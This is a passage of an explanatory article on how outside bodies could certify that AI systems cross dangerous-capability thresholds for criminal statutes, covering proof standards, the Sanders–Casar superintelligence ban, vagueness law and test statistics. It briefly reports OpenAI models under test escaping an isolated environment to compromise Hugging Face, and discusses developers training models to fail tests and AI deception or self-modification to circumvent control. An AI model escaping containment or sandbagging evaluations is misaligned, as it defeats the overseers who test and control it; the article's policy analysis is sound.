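# Third-party certification of dangerous-capability thresholds for AI systems

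## What would be certified, and what a prosecutor has to prove

In third-party certification of dangerous-capability thresholds, an outside body tests an AI system and signs a finding that the system can do a specified dangerous thing. Certification matters mostly for laws that attach penalties to what a system can do, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed at the roadside. A criminal ban on AI systems above some level of ability needs an equivalent measurement, and few prosecutors, judges or jurors could make one themselves.

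A prosecutor would learn little from testing the public product. A chatbot that declines to write attack code may be unable to write it, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments today rest on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld bad results. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts and keep considerable influence over the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A capability ban therefore needs someone with the access and skill to measure the capability, and a way to turn the measurement into evidence that a court can use.

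A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Brundage and colleagues include models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as better models arrive. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and further training that evaluators use to bring out the model's abilities.

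A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as completing a class of cyberattack unaided, at which legal or company duties change. Some companies have made roughly this kind of promise. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past undertakings by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe. A company that breaks such a promise loses some reputation, but someone can go to prison for years over a threshold in a criminal statute, so the measurement has to be more reliable.

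### Three findings an outside body can sign

In a compliance audit, the assessor checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Much of what Brundage and colleagues propose is compliance auditing. By frontier AI auditing they mean that outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check what developers claim about safety and security, and judge the developers' systems and practices by the relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, internal use of models and safety decision-making, because they think testing a single model is not enough to assess the risks. That breadth is probably right for a regulator, but it is mostly irrelevant to a prosecutor enforcing a capability ban, because whether a company followed its own plan does not show whether its model is above the legal line.

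In a safety certificate, the assessor declares a model, or the arrangements around it, acceptably safe. A House discussion draft seems to take this approach. The defined terms in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization" (IVO), a private assessor of AI systems that a government licenses or designates. Whether a model is acceptably safe depends on what it can do, how well the safeguards hold, who gets access, and how much risk a society should accept. No laboratory can measure the last of these. A refusal to certify doesn't prove much about capability either. The assessor may have refused because the company guarded the model's files carelessly or handed over too little information.

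A threshold certificate is a signed finding by an outside body, the certifier, that a named model it tested met or exceeded a defined threshold on a stated date under a stated test. The certificate is useful in a criminal court because it is limited to one fact on which guilt depends under the statute. It does not cover whether the company behaved well or whether anyone should release the model.

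The other documents may still have some use at trial. An audit report that reached a chief executive before release might help to show what she knew, and the auditor's working papers might include capability results. The defence seems more likely than the prosecution to use a safety certificate, as evidence of good faith. But neither document certifies that the model can do the forbidden thing. A developer has commercial reasons to ask for a clean audit or a safety certificate, but very little reason to ask for a finding that its model has crossed a criminal line, so a government would usually have to request the threshold certificate.

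The date and the exact version of the model matter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as a company alters the model or the software around it, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail. A criminal trial concerns past conduct, so a prosecutor needs the certificate to describe the version that the defendant deployed on the day named in the charge. If it does, later changes to the model are irrelevant to guilt. If the certifier tested a version from two months earlier, or the same model with different tools attached, the prosecutor needs other evidence to connect the test results to the deployed version.

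### An invented case

In this invented example, a statute forbids knowingly deploying a model that can complete a defined network attack unaided in at least half of attempts under a published protocol. A developer deploys a model. A certifier runs the protocol 20 times, the model completes the attack in 14 of the runs, and the certifier signs a threshold certificate reporting the result. The observed success rate is 70 per cent, above the 50 per cent threshold, but with only 20 runs the true rate could be below it. Prosecutors charge the developer.

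### Elements, burdens and standards of proof

An element is a fact that the prosecutor must prove for a conviction. The invented statute has three: the defendant deployed the model, the model had the capability that the statute describes, and the defendant knew it had that capability. The certificate bears directly on capability. It helps prove knowledge only if the prosecutor can show that the defendant had the certificate, or equivalent information, before deploying the model. It does not help prove who deployed the model. Because the prosecutor must prove each element separately, an excellent certificate cannot make up for weak evidence of knowledge.

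The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of a fact. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court derived this rule from the constitutional guarantee of due process in *In re Winship* (1970). Legislators cannot avoid it just by moving a fact from the definition of the crime to the sentencing provisions. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Court held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than a previous conviction, must also be proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. If a statute punished all unlicensed deployment with two years in prison, and deployment of a model above the threshold with twenty, the prosecutor would therefore still have to prove the model's capability for the longer sentence to apply.

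The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. If the prosecutor in the invented case offered nothing from which a reasonable jury could find the capability, the judge would have to acquit without sending the case to the jury. Testimony from the certifier about 14 successes in 20 runs would very likely be enough to get the case to the jury. The defence could still attack the test, and the jurors could disbelieve the certifier. The judge could not order them to convict, however strong the evidence.

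Defendants sometimes have to produce evidence too. If the invented statute exempted authorised security research, a legislature could reasonably require the developer to produce some evidence of its authorisation before the jury had to consider the exemption, because the developer holds the paperwork. Capability, however, is an element of the offence, so the developer can say nothing about it and still win if the prosecutor's evidence falls short.

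How sure the decision-maker has to be depends on the stage of the case and on what is at stake.

| Standard of proof | What the decision-maker must find | Where it would arise for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | A fair probability, given the facts known so far | A warrant to search the developer's servers; an indictment |
| Preponderance of the evidence ("balance of probabilities" in England and Canada) | More likely than not | Most civil suits and many civil fines |
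| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Civil cases with unusually grave consequences, where a court or legislature demands more |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure") | No reasonable doubt left on any element | A criminal conviction |

The same certificate can be enough for a search warrant but not for a conviction. A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant would probably find 14 successes in 20 runs persuasive, and could act on a written statement instead of live testimony. A trial jury would hear the certifier under cross-examination and would have to be much more confident.

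The 70 per cent in the certificate is how often the model succeeded. It is not the probability that the model is over the capability threshold, still less the probability of guilt. Courts decline to turn probable cause or reasonable doubt into percentages, so no test score corresponds to a verdict.

The grades that auditors give their own work do not convert into standards of proof. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rise as the auditor takes less on trust from the company. They place the best current practice at level 1. An auditor at level 4 could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but they regard levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. A certificate that a prosecutor brought to court today therefore could not rule out such deception. However, a developer facing prison for having too capable a model would normally want the model to look weak,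 so undetected deception would undermine a finding that the model is safe far more than a finding that it crossed the threshold. The defence has more reason to look for errors by the certifier.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the pending American proposal for a capability ban with prison terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence, roughly, as AI that outperforms humans across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on it. The sponsors were reacting in part to events that summer. According to MeriTalk's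 *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders' office cited several, including one in which OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

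The bill would also set up a licensing system. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, would stop immediately and resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that firms would also need to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

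These rules would require very different evidence from a prosecutor. An expert can estimate the number of training operations from a developer's records of chips and running time, without testing what the model can do. Deployment without approval is even easier to prove, because an official can testify that the department never gave approval. The bans on superintelligence and precursor characteristics depend on what the model can do, so a prosecutor would need something like a threshold certificate or an expert witness who had done equivalent tests.

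*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for individuals, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties would also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently and cancels its charter. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

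The bill is far from becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from the day of introduction, gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress and noted President Trump's resistance to greater government oversight of AI. Tom's Guide and Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* both place it in committee, and Landes lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

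The sponsors' accounts suggest that the government would decide whether a system had crossed the line. The proposed department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide, it could also inspect models before release and order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders summary, but such advice is much weaker than a signed finding with consequences in court. Neither that summary nor the sponsors' release on introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions a private certifier or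 attaches legal effect to any finding from outside the government. Summaries this short are weak evidence of a bill's detailed provisions. But if the statute made no provision for outside findings, a certifier's result could reach a jury only as ordinary evidence, normally through an expert witness whom the defence could cross-examine, and the jurors could decide how much weight to give it.

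## Writing a capability threshold into a criminal offence

The statute has to define the threshold that a certifier tests against. Legislators could base it on the computing power used to train a system, a score on a named test, a description of an ability, or a forecast of the harm the system would cause. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest indicator of danger. A forecast of harm is closest to what worries legislators, but nobody can measure it.

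### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled and notes that developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25. That is just over the 10^25 threshold at which the Sanders–Casar bill begins to treat a system as advanced AI. If the developer stops two days early, the total is about 0.97 × 10^25, below the threshold. A jury would only have to find how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. Lawyers could argue about whether to count abandoned runs or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model),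 but a careful drafter can settle that in the definition.

A model's size is not a reliable measure of how dangerous it is. Pasfield (2025) argues in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* that better data, better designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, all weaken the link between compute and ability. He quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used a compute threshold. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny. That seems a sensible way to choose whom to inspect, because the developer of a large but harmless model loses only some time and money, but it is much harder to justify a prison sentence on the same evidence.

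The hypothetical statute, which forbids deploying a model that completes a defined attack in at least half of attempts, defines the offence by a score on a named test. Jurors would have to find that the certifier tested the right model, that it followed the protocol, and that the model's true success rate was at least half. The developer can run the same test before release, which gives it ample warning but also lets it train the model to fail the test while leaving the underlying skill intact. Pasfield, who proposes certificates for consumer AI products, would publish sample questions but keep the real ones hidden and update them regularly so that they do not leak into training data. A criminal statute could borrow part of this approach. Just as driving examiners publish the manoeuvres and the pass mark but not the route, an agency could publish the type of attack, the scoring rule and the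 computing budget, and keep only the particular practice networks secret.

A statute can instead describe an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Jurors would hear about any relevant tests and decide whether the model had the ability. This kind of definition still works if any one test is retired, and it is harder to game. But a developer whose model is near the threshold has to guess which networks count as well defended and how often the model must succeed, since even one success in a thousand attempts could mean that it "can" break in. The drafter can reduce this uncertainty by specifying a success rate, a time limit and a budget, but each added detail makes the definition more like a named test.

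If an offence depends on a forecast of harm, jurors must make a finding about something that has not happened. Suppose an expert testifies that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, which is an expected 20 extra deaths a year. Another equally qualified expert estimates two. They may agree about every test result and differ only about how many attackers exist and how competent they are. The developer could commission its own forecast before release, but it could not know whose forecast a jury would later believe.

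### The bills' definitions of superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill defines artificial superintelligence mostly by what a system can do. On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders defined it as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of domains or tasks, or one that "can easily be modified" to do so. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed this definition. The shorter version quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The sponsors also changed the alternative definition, which covers systems able to disempower humanity. The earlier version included disempowerment by "undermining" the US government, a term that an unsympathetic prosecutor might apply to an effective propaganda tool. The later version mentions only overthrowing the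 government.

These are improvements, but a certifier would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with, since a chatbot can know more law than the average adult and less than a good barrister. The certifier would also need a list of domains. Suppose the list has ten, and the system beats people in five, including mathematics. It has not exceeded humans in most domains. If the certifier splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, the count becomes six out of eleven, and the system now exceeds humans in most domains even though its capabilities haven't changed.

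"Easily" is also a problem because it does not specify whose effort counts. A certifier could report that its engineers brought a model to the threshold with two weeks' work and $50,000 of computing, which is easy for a rival laboratory but out of reach for most hobbyists. A developer could also face prosecution over a system that had never shown the prohibited ability, because of what someone else might do to it.

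Nobody can run a test in which a system disempowers humanity. A certifier could test a system for contributing abilities, such as hacking, persuading people and copying itself to new computers, but someone would have to judge whether those abilities were "sufficient", and that judgement would be a forecast of harm.

One of the precursor characteristics, the capacity to deceive humans, is also too broad. The wording is clear enough, but it covers far more than the sponsors can have intended, including a poker program that bluffs. It is also unclear how much of the list would carry criminal penalties. According to Roll Call, Casar described a ban on systems that display these characteristics. But Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds more like a monitoring duty.

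Much of the Sanders–Casar wording resembles that of an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The older bill also defines superintelligence by what a system exhibits or "can easily be modified to exhibit", and by whether it can match or exceed people across "most domains or tasks". The system must also be able to operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, and to "potentially exhibit" a capacity to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent" human control. A certifier who found no sign of self-modification would still have to judge whether the system might have that capacity and whether the changes could plausibly circumvent human control.

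However, no penalty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill depends on that definition. The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a federal testing programme, or for deploying a system without taking part. It applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Superintelligence is mentioned only as a subject of the programme's research, which would help Congress judge whether systems might reach it. A vague term does little damage there, but Sanders and Casar use very similar words to define a crime.

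### The companies' thresholds

AI companies define dangerous capabilities in their frontier safety frameworks, which are internal policies that set out the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Companies revise these frameworks often, and the definitions below come from the versions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force during 2025.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What a test could show | What remains a judgement |
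|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "critical" cyber capability | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and writes working attacks on them | Which of the chosen systems the model broke into | How many systems are "many", and which ones count as hardened |
| Anthropic, weapons assistance | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | How much better novices perform on chosen tasks when they have the model | How much help is significant, and whether the tasks are a fair substitute for making a weapon |
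| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much faster or more often attackers succeed in practice exercises | How many attackers would use the model, what damage they would do, and how much is severe |

OpenAI's definition would be the easiest to turn into an offence. A legislature could replace "many" with a number and publish a list of reference systems. Anthropic's would need a stated improvement over what novices can do without the model, and an agreed set of tasks. Google DeepMind's depends on a forecast, so even a perfect test would leave it largely uncertain whether a model meets the definition.

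In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found similar problems across the industry. Every company scored less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores depend a good deal on the reviewers' judgement, but an outside body can't certify a model against a threshold if the company hasn't said what would meet it. California's SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

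### When a criminal law is too vague

American courts can strike down a criminal statute for vagueness. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the Supreme Court's leading modern decision, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law.
2. A criminal law denies due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it punishes, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.
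3. The Armed Career Criminal Act imposed at least 15 years on certain gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to apply this to an imagined "ordinary case" of the earlier crime, whatever the defendant had actually done, and the Act gave them no reliable way to imagine it.
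4. Judges then had to decide whether the imagined crime was risky enough, again with little guidance.
5. The two uncertainties together made the clause unconstitutionally vague. It did not matter that some crimes would obviously have qualified.

A compute threshold easily passes this test, as does a score on a published evaluation. A described ability should pass if the statute specifies the task and the conditions. "Most domains" is more likely to fail, because it depends on a list of domains that nobody has written. A developer could know everything about its system and still not know whether it crosses the threshold, and prosecutors could choose the domains to fit a particular defendant. The disempowerment definition looks even closer to *Johnson*, since jurors would have to imagine a catastrophe and then decide how much ability would be enough to cause it.

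Defenders of the bill can answer that juries routinely apply loose standards, such as whether a driver was reckless or force was unreasonable, without any instrument to measure them. *Johnson* supports this answer, because the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. A jury would be judging a real model, whereas the judges in *Johnson* had to assess an imaginary burglary or car chase.

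This answer is partly right, but it is weaker for "human cognitive performance" than for recklessness. Jurors have spent their lives watching people drive carefully and carelessly, but they have no comparable sense of what most cognitive domains are. A closer precedent may be *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), which concerned an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for public contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Although wages are easy to measure, the Supreme Court held the law too vague because workers in the same trade earned a range of wages and the locality had no clear boundary. Human performance also varies, and cognitive domains have no clear boundaries either.

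A court might well save the statute anyway by reading it narrowly, as judges prefer to do with unclear laws when they plausibly can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud offence to bribes and kickbacks. A court could similarly read "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms leading experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. That would give developers of weaker systems a defence, but it would also allow many systems that the sponsors wanted to stop. A defendant whose system did outperform everyone at almost everything would get little sympathy for arguing that the law is vague in borderline cases, although *Johnson* makes it less clear that prosecutors can rely on this point.

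Other courts would probably be more tolerant. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an uncertain definition of "medicinal product" in a criminal case, partly because professionals can be expected to take legal advice about the risks of their business. Canada's Supreme Court asks whether a law gives enough guidance for legal debate, and in *R v Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992) it upheld an offence of lessening competition "unduly". English judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights, and a declaration leaves the Act in force.

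### Whether a certifier can cure the vagueness

Suppose the statute says only "most domains", and a certifier picks 40 tasks after the developer has released its system. The system beats the human comparison group on 31 of them, which sounds to the jury like proof of "most". But the certifier chose the tasks, how to group them and the comparison group. The certificate accurately reports the result of that test, but the developer had no way of knowing in advance what the test would be. Certification has hidden the statute's vagueness without removing it, and has arguably made it worse, because jurors may be less likely to question a number than the word "most".

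The offence is easier to defend in court if officials publish the test protocol first. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court recognised that administrative rules could narrow a law that might otherwise be too vague. Congress can also let an agency define part of a crime, within limits. *Touby v. United States* (1991) upheld the Attorney General's power to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, with criminal penalties for making them. With similar authority, a department could adopt a list of domains, a human comparison group and a passing score, and prosecutors could charge anyone who later deployed a system that scored above it. An order addressed to one developer would give even clearer notice.

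If a private certifier could change the test protocol whenever it liked, it could change what counts as a crime. Since *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court has objected to giving private parties regulatory power over others. It would be safer to let the certifier propose a test that takes effect only if officials adopt it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is stricter about its compute threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This keeps elected politicians responsible for the threshold, but the process is probably too slow for tests that become outdated within a year as models improve.

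### What the accused must know

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. For a capability ban, the hard question is whether the accused must know what the system can do, know that the law forbids it, or both.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired that way for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle subject to the law. A developer whose model has an undiscovered hacking capability is in much the same position.

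*McFadden v. United States* (2015) gives prosecutors two ways to prove a defendant's knowledge. McFadden sold "bath salts", stimulants that federal law treated as illegal because they closely resembled listed drugs. The Court held that prosecutors could show either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew what it was and knew the features that made it resemble a listed drug, even if he had never heard of the law. Under a similarly worded capability ban, prosecutors could show that an executive believed her lawyers when they told her the model was illegal, even if she could not say which ability put it over the line. They could instead show that she knew the model had completed the forbidden attack in most of its test runs.

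In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the accused had entered the country on a student visa, stayed after his university dismissed him, and later fired guns at a shooting range. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" possessed a gun while in the country illegally. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about his immigration status as well as the gun. Without that status, his conduct would have been lawful. Capability plays the same role in an AI offence, since deploying software is normally lawful.

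*Rehaif* also bears on mistakes about the law. If the statute sets the limit at 50 per cent, an executive who knows her model scores 70 per cent but believes the limit is 80 per cent has made an ordinary mistake of law, which is normally no defence. If the offence is deploying a model "designated" by a government department, the designation is a fact about the model, and prosecutors would probably have to prove that she knew of it. Congress could go further and limit the offence to people who knew they were breaking the law.

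The Court said in *McFadden* that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness because it protects people who commit a crime unknowingly. That works well when the disputed fact is a success rate, but much less well when the dispute is over a phrase like "most domains". An executive may know every test result and honestly believe that the prosecution has drawn up the wrong list of domains. If knowing the results is enough to convict her, the knowledge requirement has not protected her from the vague wording. But if she must also believe that the label fits, almost any executive could avoid conviction by taking the view that it does not.

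According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar bill would cover people who violate it recklessly, and recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Here, that is the risk that the model exceeds the capability threshold. An executive is not reckless merely for worrying about AI in general, and one who never suspected that this model had the prohibited capability is at most negligent.

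Suppose that, under the invented statute, the developer's own staff run the attack 20 times before release and the model succeeds in eight, which is below the 50 per cent limit. But a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would score eight or fewer about a quarter of the time, and the head of testing warns in a memo that better tools would probably raise the score. The chief executive reads the memo, cancels the follow-up test because it would delay the launch, and releases the model. If a certifier later shows that the model exceeded the limit, a jury could reasonably find her reckless, because she knew of a substantial risk, could easily have reduced it, and ignored it for commercial reasons.

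Suppose a developer's model succeeds in two of 20 test runs with the best tools available, and an outside tester gets a similar result. She releases the model, and six months later somebody finds a technique that raises its success rate to 60 per cent. She was wrong about the capability, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that she consciously disregarded a substantial risk when she released it. If the statute also covers keeping a model in service, she might become reckless from the day she learns of the technique.

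An executive could try to avoid liability by running no tests, but the law partly prevents this. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), someone who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. This wilful blindness rule would cover an executive who cancels a test because she expects a bad result, but not one who was never curious enough to commission a test. A legislature that wants to rely on the mental-state element would therefore need to impose a separate duty to test.

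## What capability tests can prove

Even if developers have a duty to test their models, a jury still needs to know how much a test result proves. Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and how. They build tasks that stand in for that misuse, elicit the model's abilities and score repeated runs. They then infer what the model could do outside the laboratory. A mistake at any step can lead them to misjudge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

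### Choosing the threat and the tasks

In the running example, the threat model might be a criminal who has stolen one employee's password and wants control of the whole company network. If the real danger is an attack on power stations, which run different software, even a perfect test of the company network attack measures the wrong ability. Unless the statute specifies the test, the defence can argue that the certifier tested a different ability from the one the law forbids.

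The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a task much like the one in the running example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

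That average is useful for tracking progress, but a certifier should not treat it as a success rate of 22 in 32. If the harm depends on completing the attack, only the three full completions count.

A model can also score well because test questions and answers have leaked into its training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra still did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A certifier who relied on the old test alone could not have shown whether the model had worked out the attacks or remembered them.

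### The same model with different tools

Elicitation can change a score greatly without any change to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores from September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent, at lower cost, on a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

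Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness and 35.2 per cent on the standard one. At "low", it scored only 17.5 per cent on the standard harness, so evaluators can't assume that more reasoning always helps.

Both headline scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other to measure how a model performs with memory features its developer designed. If a criminal limit were set at 80 per cent, Astra would be legal on one harness and illegal on the other, so a certificate that didn't name the harness would be almost useless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that widely repeated news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6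 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness.

Test results also depend on the computing budget, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

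Small changes to a request can change a test's result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes in format. The paper proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of operating conditions before anyone tests a system. A retest on the same terms would then confirm or defeat the certificate. The paper's statistical tools measure reliability under random disturbances and would not measure a capability such as hacking. But setting the terms first makes the result more reliable, and also gives developers fair notice of a criminal threshold.

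Even a conscientious certifier can produce a false result by trying several sets of instructions and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40 per cent, below the statute's limit of 50. The certifier tries five sets of instructions, with 20 runs each, and none of them changes the true rate. There is still about a 75 per cent chance that at least one set will score 10 or more out of 20. If the certifier reports only that set, it mistakes a chance result for the effect of better instructions. The certifier can avoid this error by using the early runs only to choose the instructions, then basing the result on fresh runs.

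### How much 20 runs can show

In the running example, the model completed the attack in 14 of 20 runs, or 70 per cent. A statistician would normally report a range with that figure, to allow for luck. The exact 95 per cent interval is about 46 to 88 per cent. Over many tests, at least 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. Because this interval includes the statutory limit of 50 per cent, the test has not clearly shown that the model is over the limit. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would succeed in 14 or more of 20 runs about 6 per cent of the time.

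One more success would have raised the lower end of the interval to about 51 per cent. A prison sentence should not depend on one run, so more runs are needed. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent, well above the limit.

In both AISI results, ten runs were too few to show whether the model's true success rate was above or below 50 per cent. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent.

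The newer version succeeded twice as often, but this is weak evidence of improvement because two identical models, each with a true success rate of 45 per cent, would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

This kind of interval accounts only for random variation between runs. Suppose the certifier runs the model five times on each of four practice networks, and it always succeeds on three and always fails on the fourth. The model has succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, but the certifier has learnt about only four networks. Another 80 runs on the same four would narrow the interval without revealing anything about a fifth. If the statute is about company networks in general, the certifier needs more networks as well as more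 runs.

A statistical confidence level is not a standard of proof. If a 95 per cent confidence interval lies wholly above the limit, chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the score. But a jury can't be 95 per cent sure of the capability on that basis, because the tasks, the harness or the scoring may be flawed.

### What counts as a success

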